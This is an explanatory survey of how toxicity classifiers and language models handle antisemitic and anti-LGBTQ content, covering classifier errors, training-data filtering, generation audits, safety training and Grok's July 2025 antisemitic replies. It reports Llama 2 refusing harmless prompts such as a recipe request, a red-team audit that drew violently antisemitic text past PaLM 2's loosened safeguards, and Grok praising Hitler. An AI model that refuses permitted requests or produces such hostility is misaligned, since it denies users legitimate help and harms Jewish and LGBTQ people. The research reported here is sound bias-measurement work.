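A classifier that ranks texts well by toxicity can still mislabel many of them, because the labels also depend on the cut-off. Across all groups in ToxiGen, Perspective labelled only 1.2% of harmless texts as toxic but missed 75.4% of the hostile ones. Google's service (a separate product from Perspective) had the opposite problem with texts about Jews. It labelled 385 out of 400 as toxic when only 200 were, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

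Providers can also change a service without telling its users. The review by Hartmann and colleagues reports that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Perspective scores from different years may therefore not be comparable, even for the same text.

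General-purpose language models are now common as judges. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on social media comments that people had already rated. The models answered the same ten questions as the human raters, on matters such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. The researchers then fitted an equation that separates the comment from the rater:

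log odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the rater − threshold for that answer − adjustment for the group targeted

The first two terms came from the human ratings. All nine models were less reluctant than the median person to flag comments. The last term measures whether a model treats comments about one group differently from what its general reluctance would predict. Across 5,990 comments, most models rated comments as hateful more readily when the target was Jewish, and generally less readily when the target was gay. If people found a comment about Jews and a comment about gay people equally hateful, such a model would tend to rate the one about Jews as worse. The equation uses human opinion as its standard, so it can't show whether the models or the people were more accurate.

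Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

### Antisemitism without slurs

Classifiers also make the opposite error and miss coded hostility. Halevy trained two simple classifiers on 4,630 tweets, and both missed antisemitic posts that used triple brackets but no slur, such as one about a politician who won by "not being the (((other))) candidate". Halevy then added encyclopedia entries on antisemitic history and slang to the tweets that mentioned the entries' subjects, and retrained versions caught some of these posts. The data set had only 380 hateful tweets, too few for firm statistical conclusions.

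Larger models contain far more information about this history but still make many mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama, QwQ and DeepSeek families. They used 11,315 tweets from 2019 to 2023. Human annotators had labelled 1,953 of them antisemitic, following the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which describes antisemitism as a perception of Jews that may be expressed as hatred towards them. Many governments have adopted the definition, but it is controversial, mainly because some of its accompanying examples concern criticism of Israel.

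The researchers measured performance with the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are antisemitic) with recall (the share of antisemitic posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 0.66, with detailed step-by-step instructions and a majority vote over 30 replies. If its precision and recall were both 0.66, the model would miss about a third of the antisemitic posts, and about a third of the posts it flagged would not be antisemitic.

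Patel and colleagues also read 260 posts that all eight models had misclassified. Most of the false alarms contained offensive or stereotyped language, and most of the misses were quotations or news reports. The models also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that formed an anti-Jewish slur, and the nickname of the baseball player Kiké Hernández, which resembles the same slur. Some of the misses may be due more to the labels than to the models, because the annotators could look at images, links and replies, while the models had only the text of the post.

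*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise reports of antisemitic acts. Toxicity classifiers are unsuited to this task because a report that someone painted a swastika on a fence contains no abuse. The researchers tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on 8,932 short descriptions of incidents collected by two campaigning organisations. They left out incidents labelled only as hostile to Israel, keeping those that would count as antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and a rival one, the Jerusalem Declaration. When the prompt gave no definition of antisemitism, both models recognised over 93% of the incidents in each collection. GPT-4o also didn't misclassify any of the thousands of invented reports of harmless events, such as Passover meals and folk dance classes.

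GPT-4o did much worse on real news. On 224 articles from student newspapers, selected for words related to Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza, it had a precision of 27.0% and a recall of 52.6%. Only 19 articles described an antisemitic incident. The percentages imply that the model flagged 37 articles and was right about 10 of them. It labelled 84% of the articles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 92%. With so few incidents, the recall is very uncertain, and the result is consistent with anything from about 32% to 73%. Precision was probably lower than on the invented reports because those contained nothing resembling an incident, whereas newspaper articles about protests, lawsuits and the war in Gaza often do.

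### Reclaimed slurs and queer slang

Many LGBTQ people use anti-LGBTQ slurs for themselves or their friends, with affection or pride. Whether such a word is abusive depends largely on who is speaking, which a classifier usually can't determine. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) found that people were much less likely to consider a slur harmful when the writer belonged to the group it refers to.

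In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. A third of the posts contained a slur for gay men. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a system designed to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

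The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems because the researchers told the human judges to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. But when the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, some systems improved and others got worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, with a new line in its policy that allowed reclaimed language. The change also lowered its scores for derogatory posts, so it became more likely to miss real abuse.

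Slurs are a small part of queer slang. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing more than 500 slang terms from film and television subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts. They ran two classifiers on the sentences and counted scores above 0.5 as toxic. The classifier used to filter hate speech from Dolma, an open training set, flagged 7.81% of them. A version of HateBERT known for detecting implied hatred flagged 31.16%. Some of the terms with high scores are not slurs, such as "drag family" and "throw shade" (to insult someone, usually subtly), both from drag culture. Some of these flags are not clear mistakes, since volunteers who checked a sample agreed only moderately with the main annotator about what was harmful.

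### How errors can create or hide a difference between groups

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 replies about Christians and 1,000 about Jews, and 50 in each set are hostile. A classifier catches 80% of the hostile replies in both sets. It also flags 2% of the harmless replies about Christians and 12% of those about Jews, because it has learned to associate the word "Jew" with abuse. The first two rows of the table show the result.

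| Replies about | Hostile replies | Hostile replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 50 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Jews, with more false alarms | 50 | 40 | 114 | 154 |
| Jews, with coded hostility | 100 | 30 | 18 | 48 |

A researcher who looked only at the totals would report that the model was 2.6 times as toxic about Jews as about Christians, although it treated the two groups equally. In the third row, the false alarm rate is 2% for both groups, but the model is twice as hostile to Jews. It appears to treat Jews better than Christians because it expresses this hostility in coded language, and the classifier catches only 30% of it.

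Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the classifier errs for each group:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of hostile text caught − false alarm rate)

For the second row, this gives (0.154 − 0.12) ÷ (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.05, the correct 5%. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of the model's own replies about each group. Error rates from another data set may not apply, as the differences between Civil Comments and ToxiGen suggest.

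### What filters remove from training data

Developers also filter the text that models learn from. The crudest method is to delete every web page that contains a word on a list. Google filtered C4, its large collection of web pages, this way, using a list of obscene and otherwise unwanted words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the filter had removed ordinary writing by and about LGBTQ people. For example, such a filter can delete a page of health advice for gay men because it contains a single sexual term.

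Google and DeepMind have reported removing text flagged by the toxicity classifier Perspective from their training data, according to a review by Hartmann and colleagues. Text that Perspective flags by mistake is therefore removed too. Citing a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues argue that such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of LGBTQ content and African-American English, and leaves models worse at understanding and producing the language of these communities. Researchers who then use Perspective to evaluate the filtered model are unlikely to notice the loss.

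Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined the output of models altered to write less abusive text. In an ordinary model's output, "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts and 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged. For a model trained on strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged texts. Filtering could produce this increase without making the model write more hostile text about gay people. If it eliminated most of the open abuse, harmless sentences containing "gay" would make up more of what Perspective still flagged. One of the researchers read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. Human raters found the output of a less strictly filtered model as grammatical and comprehensible as the ordinary model's, so a general quality check would not necessarily reveal whether filtering had harmed particular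 groups.

Evidence on more recent training sets comes mainly from open models. Dolma's classifier flagged 7.81% of harmless slang sentences, which roughly indicates how much of this text its filter could remove, though the loss depends on the cut-off. Veloso and colleagues also compared small models trained on 25 mixtures of data. Those trained on mixtures with text from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, generally predicted queer slang better than those trained on mixtures with FineWeb, a cleaned selection from the same archive. FineWeb's makers filtered for quality in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing toxic text.

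In the same experiment, models that were worse at predicting queer slang tended to have lower stereotype scores on WinoQueer. The correlation was weak (−0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.07) and could be due to chance. If it is real, removing text about LGBTQ people may make a model look less biased while making it worse at understanding them. But reducing bias need not conflict with understanding LGBTQ people. When the researchers trained a small open model further on their harmless slang sentences, its stereotype scores fell for every LGBTQ group tested.

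The companies behind the leading commercial models generally do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot measure what their filters have removed.

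## Toxicity and sentiment in randomly sampled text

A generation test examines text that the model writes, unlike a sentence-pair test, which compares sentences that researchers wrote. The tester gives the model an unfinished sentence or a request that names a group, collects many replies, and scores each one with a classifier or a word list. The tester then changes only the group's name, repeats the process, and compares the scores.

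### Averages, extremes and regard

Testers can compare average replies or the worst ones. Mean toxicity is the average score over all replies. Expected maximum toxicity, which Gehman and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses only the worst reply to each prompt:

expected maximum toxicity = average, over all prompts, of the highest toxicity score among 25 sampled replies

The two measures can behave very differently. In the earlier example of the gay neighbour, a hostile word had a probability of 0.02. Suppose that a classifier scores a reply 0.9 with that word and 0.1 without it. The chance that at least one of 25 replies contains the word is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40%, so the expected maximum score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.40, or about 0.42. The table shows the same calculation at the three temperatures used before.

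| Temperature | Hostile replies | Mean toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.116 | 0.417 |
| 1.5 | 5.7% | 0.146 | 0.716 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the mean by less than half and the expected maximum more than sixfold. The expected maximum also rises with the number of replies, and at T = 1 it would be 0.79 with 100 replies per prompt instead of 25. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same temperature and number of replies. A single harmless reply that the classifier misjudges as toxic can also set the score for a whole prompt.

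A text's tone may differ from its attitude to the person it describes. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) measures that attitude using "regard", which Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a measure of the social respect a text expresses towards a group. The researchers replace the group's name with "xyz" so that the name itself cannot affect the result, and a classifier then scores the sentence as negative, neutral or positive. In one example, GPT-4o supplied the word "prostitute" to complete a sentence about how a classmate had earned a living. The sentiment tool scored that word as exactly neutral, while the regard classifier gave the sentence 0.99 out of 1 for negative regard.

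### Completions from models without safety training

Much of the published evidence of bias against LGBTQ people comes from masked models such as BERT, which are trained only to predict text. Researchers usually took the most probable words instead of sampling at random, so their results don't cover rare outputs.

In *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and BERTweet, a model trained on tweets. They combined LGBTQ identity terms with openings such as "should work as a" and "dreams of being a", and had each model supply the missing word. The percentages they report are consistent with 705 sentences per model. On average, 7.1% of the most probable words were on a list of hurtful terms, and the toxicity classifier Perspective API rated 12.8% of the completed sentences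 as attacks on someone's identity.

These averages have no matching figure for straight and cisgender people, so they don't measure a difference between groups. The scoring also inflates them somewhat, because the word list counts "homosexual" as hurtful and the classifier could see the identity terms, which it tends to associate with abuse. The most quoted result is that 87% of completions for one identity were attacks. That figure represents 13 of the 15 sentences the larger BERT completed for "demisexual". When the researchers read those 13, they judged four to be positive or neutral, which leaves nine of 15, or 60%. The best evidence of a real difference is for BERTweet. Hurtful words made up 11.4% of its completions here and 3.5% in an earlier version of the test, which used terms for men and women.

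In *QueerBench*, Sosto and Barrón-Cedeño (2024) tested eight masked language models on 8,268 sentences and reported average harmfulness of 16.9% for queer subjects and 9.2% for others. The scores they list for individual models do not support this gap, since they average 9.9% for queer subjects and 9.2% for others. Both RoBERTa models scored higher for the non-queer subjects.

The formula has problems of its own:

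harmfulness = (|average sentiment| × 20 + hurtful-word matches per 100 sentences + toxicity flags per 100 sentences) ÷ 3

The formula uses the absolute value of sentiment, so friendly words raise the harmfulness score as much as hostile ones. It also adds up the matches across all the words a model supplies for a sentence, which probably explains most of the rise in the average for queer subjects, from 3.5 with one word to 16.2 with five. Nozza and colleagues divided by the number of words, and their hurtful-word rate fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.0%.

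Both studies leave open whether a model reacts to queer identities in particular or to any mention of sexuality. Sosto and colleagues addressed this with 3,100 prompts about ordinary people, such as a neighbour or cousin. Each prompt gave the person no label, one of 20 queer labels, or one of ten non-queer labels, such as "heterosexual" or "cisgender". The four masked models tended to produce the most negative sentiment and the most toxic text for queer labels, but non-queer labels also led to more toxic text than no label. In the larger BERT, the most frequent completion was "teacher" for people without a label and "prostitute" for both labelled groups. Someone who compared only "the gay neighbour" with "the neighbour" would have attributed the whole difference to the neighbour being gay.

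Left-to-right models without safety training have also produced a lot of negative text about gay people. UNESCO's researchers prompted models to complete sentences beginning "a gay person is", and nadja.co's *Generative AI shows clear gender and racial bias, UNESCO finds* (2024) reports that 70% of the content from Llama 2 and 60% from GPT-2 was negative. Negative content is not necessarily hostile. One GPT-2 example says gay people had no rights, which could begin a sympathetic passage on history. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a figure for "a straight person is", since mentioning any sexuality may make a completion more negative.

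### Completions from chat models

In the same UNESCO tests, ChatGPT produced positive or neutral content in over 80% of cases for every group, according to nadja.co. For Llama 2, the figure for gay people was at most 30%. The models differ in more than their training on human feedback, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from that training.

Sosto and colleagues ran their three kinds of prompt on ten newer models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, asking for one word at a temperature of 0. Toxicity differed significantly between the kinds of prompt in all four masked models but in only three of the ten newer ones: Gemma 3 27B and the commercial models GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Queer labels did not lead to the most toxic text in any of those three. The two commercial models produced their most toxic text about people with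 no label, and Gemma produced its most toxic text about people with non-queer labels.

The results for regard were less favourable. GPT-4o showed no significant difference in toxicity (p = 0.60), but it had one of the largest differences in negative regard among the models, and queer labels received the most negative scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern in regard. These models rarely wrote anything abusive about queer people but sometimes described them with less respect than other people. A temperature of 0 may exaggerate the difference, since the models' next most probable words were often less biased than the most probable one.

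### Stories in which the model chooses the details

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They sampled 1,000 replies from each model for each of 100 prompts, using the default consumer settings. The researchers call these "base models", but ChatGPT and Claude are chat models. The prompts described Americans at school, at work or in relationships, without specifying anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. The models supplied these details, which the researchers inferred mostly from names and pronouns.

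The measure of omission was a group's share of the characters divided by its share of the US population in census figures. A value of 1 would mean the stories matched the population. The typical value for non-binary characters was 0.10. Fewer than 3% of the romances involved a couple other than a man and a woman, and the values for these other couples ranged from 0.04 for two non-binary people to 0.28 for two women. The method misses gay characters whose partners the story doesn't mention, so it works better for romances than for classroom stories.

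Half of the prompts set up an unequal relationship, such as one between a social worker and a client. In the workplace stories, the researchers counted 12 openly gay or transgender characters, of whom ten were in the weaker role and none was in the stronger one. In a typical story, a social worker finds a home for a teenager whose parents have thrown her out for being gay. In all 32 stories about money with a non-binary character named Alex, Alex relied on a partner. By comparison, the man was in the stronger position in 66.4% of 14,282 stories about unequal finances in a heterosexual couple. The Alex stories use one name and a narrow set of prompts, so they do not establish how the models portray non-binary people in general. Because the stories are sympathetic, toxicity and sentiment classifiers would probably not detect this pattern of weaker and dependent roles.

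That study did not look at religion. A larger one by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, covers both LGBTQ and Jewish characters and much newer models. It contains about 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish, non-binary or rich, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Three language models then worked out the character's other traits from the story. The researchers measured each association by its lift:

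lift = share of characters with trait B when the prompt specified trait A ÷ share with trait B across all prompts of that type

If 5% of all the characters generated from prompts that specify a religion work in finance, and 12% of the Jewish characters do, the lift is 12 divided by 5, or 2.4. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the UK to rate whether these reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. The table gives some of those the researchers list for LGBTQ and Jewish characters.

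| Fact in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models (of 23) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
| Asexual | has no children | 22 | 5.1 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| Has a high income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Jewish | works in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 |
| Transgender | single | 6 | 2.5 |
| Politically progressive | gay or lesbian | 3 | 2.4 |

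The association between Jews and finance appears in both directions, but the lifts are very different. When the prompt specifies a job in finance, it leaves the character's religion open. If 1% of characters in stories about work were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would mean that 8.8% of the characters in finance were Jewish. A high lift can therefore come from a small number of stories.

Models can produce all of the associations in the table without using an unkind word, which helps explain how they can do so and still do well on established tests. Le Jeune and colleagues note that a Claude Opus model scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used test of whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions.

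The two story studies use different standards of fairness. Shieh and colleagues compare stories with the population, so a model that reproduced census figures exactly would count as fair. In *StereoTales*, a fair model would give characters the same mix of jobs whatever their identity. If non-binary people were three times as likely as others to work in the arts, a model that matched reality would pass the first test and fail the second. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that repeating a true pattern can still reinforce an unfair generalisation. That is a reasonable argument about harm, but their counts cannot show whether a model reproduces a real difference, exaggerates it or invents one.

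### Prompt wording and compression

Small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Sosto and colleagues found that openings about how a person "is seen" or "often behaves" led to more negative regard than their other openings, so a model's average depends partly on the mix of openings. Le Jeune and colleagues compared a neutral story prompt with one that asked for diverse and inclusive characters and one that told the model not to use stereotypes. Forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, while asking for diversity gave about the same number as the neutral prompt.

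The language of the prompt also affected which stereotypes appeared. In *StereoTales*, about half of a model's harmful associations showed up in only one or two of the ten languages. An English-only test would miss many of them, so a model with a low bias score in English may still be biased in Arabic or Dutch.

The version of the model also matters. Companies and hobbyists often compress open models by quantization, which stores a model's parameters, or weights, less precisely. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a 3-bit weight only 8. The compressed model runs on cheaper hardware, but its word probabilities change slightly, so a safety test of the original may not apply to it.

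In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) compressed four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them for bias concerning gender, race and religion, but not sexual orientation. Compression lowered toxicity, moved sentiment slightly from positive towards neutral, and left the differences between groups on both measures roughly unchanged. Its effect on stereotypes depended on the test, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one compression method show.

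| Precision of weights | Exam questions right (%) | Stereotype score (RedditBias) | Bias on unanswerable questions (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 73.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 bits | 62.0 | 73.3 | 5.7 |
| 4 bits | 64.8 | 72.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 bits | 42.6 | 66.7 | 13.0 |

BBQ includes questions that the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer, and its bias score measures how far a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers them. At 3 bits, the model's answers to these questions became more stereotyped, even though its sentence-pair score moved closer to the neutral 50. A likely reason is that coarse rounding makes all of the model's predictions less reliable and leaves it less able to recognise that a question has no answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model, scored 2.2 on the same questions both before compression and at 3 bits. Toxicity may also have fallen partly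 because compression damaged the models, which gave fewer useful answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues always took the most probable word, so their results don't show how compression affects rare replies.

### Two audits of antisemitism in open models

The tests described so far used neutral or mildly suggestive prompts. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) pressed models from 2023 for hostile text to test their safeguards. They collected 1.34 million replies from ten models, including Google's PaLM 2 and several smaller open ones. Many replies were violently antisemitic. Others attacked LGBTQ people, though the starting prompts had not named them. A language model classified 94.9% of the 10,484 replies that mentioned the Holocaust as misrepresenting it, for example by denying it or blaming Jews for it. The researchers' own reading of 200 replies agreed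 with that result.

The audit shows that the models could produce such text and that their safeguards often failed to stop it. The researchers were trying to elicit hostility and had set PaLM 2's filters to their most permissive level, so the audit does not estimate how often an ordinary user would see such text. The same attempts failed on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Google strengthened PaLM 2's safeguards after the researchers reported their findings.

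A model that refuses to write hostile text may still associate a group with hostile claims. *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five open models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Gemma 2) without requiring them to write anything. The study used 1,000 stereotyped or hateful statements with the name of the group removed, and calculated how much the descriptive words in each statement raised the probability of each possible group.

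The calculation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. Suppose a statement has two descriptive words. The model gives "Jews" a probability of 0.10 if both words are hidden, 0.16 if only the first is visible, 0.14 if only the second is, and 0.30 if both are. The first word adds 0.06 on its own and 0.16 when the second is already visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.11. The second word's value is 0.09. The two values add up to 0.20, the full rise in probability. The researchers averaged the values of the descriptive words for each group, converted the averages into shares that add up to one, and averaged those shares over all the statements. With ten groups, a model that associated the statements equally with every group would give each a share of 0.10.

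Jews were among the three groups most strongly associated with the statements in four of the five models. Newer models were not always less biased. Gemma 2 showed much stronger antisemitic and anti-Muslim associations than Gemma, while Llama 3 was the least biased overall. The models had the same order of overall bias on both sets of statements, one of 100 and one of 900, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual statements.

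The meaning of these associations is less clear. To check their method, Dutta and colleagues showed that Llama 3 associated the word "Holocaust" more strongly with Jews than with other groups, as any well-informed model should. As with sentence-pair scores, some of the other associations may come from text that reports or condemns a slander. The method cannot distinguish a model that has learned whom a slander targets from one that is inclined to repeat it, so it is better evidence of the associations models have learned than of what they would write.

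### How many replies a test needs

Neither audit measures how often a chat model would write something hostile about Jewish or gay people in ordinary use. That rate may be very low, and measuring a low rate takes far more replies than most tests collect. If a model writes a hostile reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent replies is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

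If one reply in 10,000 is hostile, a test of 1,000 replies has a 9.5% chance of catching at least one. The tester would need about 30,000 replies to raise that chance to 95%. Yet a service that gave a million such replies would produce about 100 hostile ones. Openly gay and transgender characters were about this rare in the study by Shieh and colleagues, who counted 12 in 150,000 workplace stories, or one in 12,500. A sample of 1,000 stories would probably have contained none.

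A test that finds nothing still limits how high the rate can be. For 300 replies without a hostile one, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that solves:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05

A tester who found no hostile replies about Jews in 300 could say only that the rate was probably below about 1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 hostile replies in a million. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

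Comparing hostility toward two groups takes even more samples than measuring it for one. Suppose a model writes hostile replies about Christians 1 time in 10,000 and about Jews 2 times in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 235,000 replies for each group. Classifier errors are also a serious problem when hostile replies are this rare. If 100 of a million replies were hostile, a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to read everything it flagged to find the hostile replies.

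The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of replies. Suppose a model is hostile in response to only one of 100 prompts, and in only 1% of its replies to that prompt, which is again one in 10,000 overall. A tester who picked one prompt at random and sampled 1,000 replies would have only about a 1% chance of finding the problem. Sampling ten replies to each prompt would take the same effort and raise the chance to nearly 10%.

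## What safety training changes, and how open hostility has returned

Chat models rarely give hostile replies, largely because safety training makes them more likely to give replies that people or other models prefer. On standard tests, this training can nearly eliminate openly hostile text about Jewish and LGBTQ people. It does much less to reduce stereotypes that the people or models judging the replies don't notice. In 2025, open hostility returned in one chatbot after a change to its instructions, and in another model after unrelated further training.

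### From judged replies to new probabilities

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper introducing Meta's open models of that name, describes the process. Meta first trained a base model on 27,540 examples of good answers. Annotators then wrote prompts, and two versions of the model each produced a reply, at varying temperatures. The annotator chose the better reply and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and some for safety. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both replies were unsafe, so the annotator had to pick the less bad one.

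People cannot judge every reply that a model might write, so Meta trained further models, called reward models, to predict the annotators' choices. A reward model gives each reply a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the predicted choice:

probability that an annotator prefers reply A = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(reward of A − reward of B)</sup>)

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a reply whose reward is 6 higher than the other's has a 99.8% chance. Some developers replace the annotators with a language model that follows written principles to make the original comparisons.

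In the final step, the chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. If this step worked perfectly, the result would be:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e<sup>reward ÷ β</sup> ÷ (sum of the same product over all replies)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting point. Suppose a user asks for a story about Daniel, who is Jewish, and only three replies are possible. The numbers are invented, and β = 1.

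| Reply | Old probability | Reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly story, Daniel is a gardener | 0.65 | 3 | 0.684 |
| Friendly story, Daniel works in finance | 0.30 | 3 | 0.316 |
| Openly hostile story | 0.05 | −3 | 0.0001 |

The hostile story drops from one reply in 20 to about one in 7,700. The finance story becomes slightly more common, because the two friendly stories share the probability that the hostile one lost. The annotators have made no mistake, since they see two replies at a time and both friendly stories are pleasant to read. The stereotype appears only if someone counts Daniel's jobs over hundreds of stories and compares them with a Christian character's.

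Even a difference that annotators notice may be too slight for a reward model to learn. When annotators had called one reply significantly better, Meta's safety reward model scored that reply higher in 94.3% of pairs. When they had called it negligibly better or were unsure, the figure was 55.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

In practice, training adjusts parameters that all replies share, so it can strengthen or weaken associations that nobody evaluated. That may be why, in the models Ovalle and colleagues tested, preference training often favoured stigmatising sentences about transgender and nonbinary people.

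### Filters and standing instructions

Developers have two other ways to stop hostile replies, and neither changes the model's parameters. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's finished reply and blocks it if it is hostile. Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are text that the developer places before every conversation. Like any other text in the prompt, they change the probabilities of the next words, and their effect ends when the developer removes them.

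Meta's team also put an instruction before a prompt, such as a request for a "safe and positive" response, then trained the model on its replies so that it would answer that way without the instruction. This sometimes made the model give vague answers or refuse harmless questions.

Someone who tests a public chatbot sees the combined effect of training, instructions and filters. If the chatbot never writes anything hostile about gay people, the tester can't tell which of the three is responsible, or what would happen if the company changed one of them.

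### Toxicity before and after training

Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers often release both the base model and the chat model. Meta prompted both with statements from the ToxiGen data set and scored the continuations with a classifier. The table gives the percentage labelled toxic.

| Model | Jewish, before | Jewish, after | LGBTQ, before | LGBTQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
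| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Llama 2 34B | 27 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| MPT 7B | 26 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| Falcon 7B | 19 | 11 | 16 | 6 |

The toxicity of MPT and Falcon, two open models from other developers, fell by between about a quarter and three-fifths after they were trained to follow instructions. Further training therefore does not necessarily remove hostile text, and the result probably depends on how much of the training concerns safety.

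Many ToxiGen statements already imply hostility, and a base model tends to continue it, so the "before" figures do not mean that Llama 2 attacked Jews in nearly a third of ordinary replies. All 12 base models in Meta's comparison produced more toxic text about Jewish people than about LGBTQ people, but each group had its own prompts, which may explain the difference.

The zeros are also uncertain because the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 536 replies about Jewish people and 604 about LGBTQ people for each model. A model with no toxic replies in samples of that size could still have a true rate as high as about 0.5%. ChatGPT's results, 0.19% for Jewish people and 0.66% for LGBTQ people, would be one and four toxic replies, too few to show a difference between the groups.

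Meta also measured sentiment, using the openings of Wikipedia articles as prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score for Judaism across the four sizes of Llama 2 rose from 0.34 in the base models to 0.47 in the chat models, while Christianity's rose from 0.29 to 0.52. Scores improved for all five religions, but Judaism went from the highest to the lowest. The scores vary considerably between model sizes, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. Still, training that eliminates toxic text for every group does not necessarily improve the tone equally for each. The sentiment test had no category for sexual orientation.

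As Meta increased the share of safety examples in training, its model also refused more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, with the refusal rate rising from 15% to 27%. It declined, for example, to give a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack. If a model refused harmless questions about gay or Jewish people more often than other harmless questions, a toxicity test would count every refusal as a success.

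Llama 2 is old, but few other models have such a complete public record. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) used it as a case study because, of the leading chat models considered, only Llama 2 was both open and adequately documented. Low toxicity has since become normal. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity scores for most of the models it compared, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones.

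### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, linked people with Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, and called itself "MechaHitler". Senators complained in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

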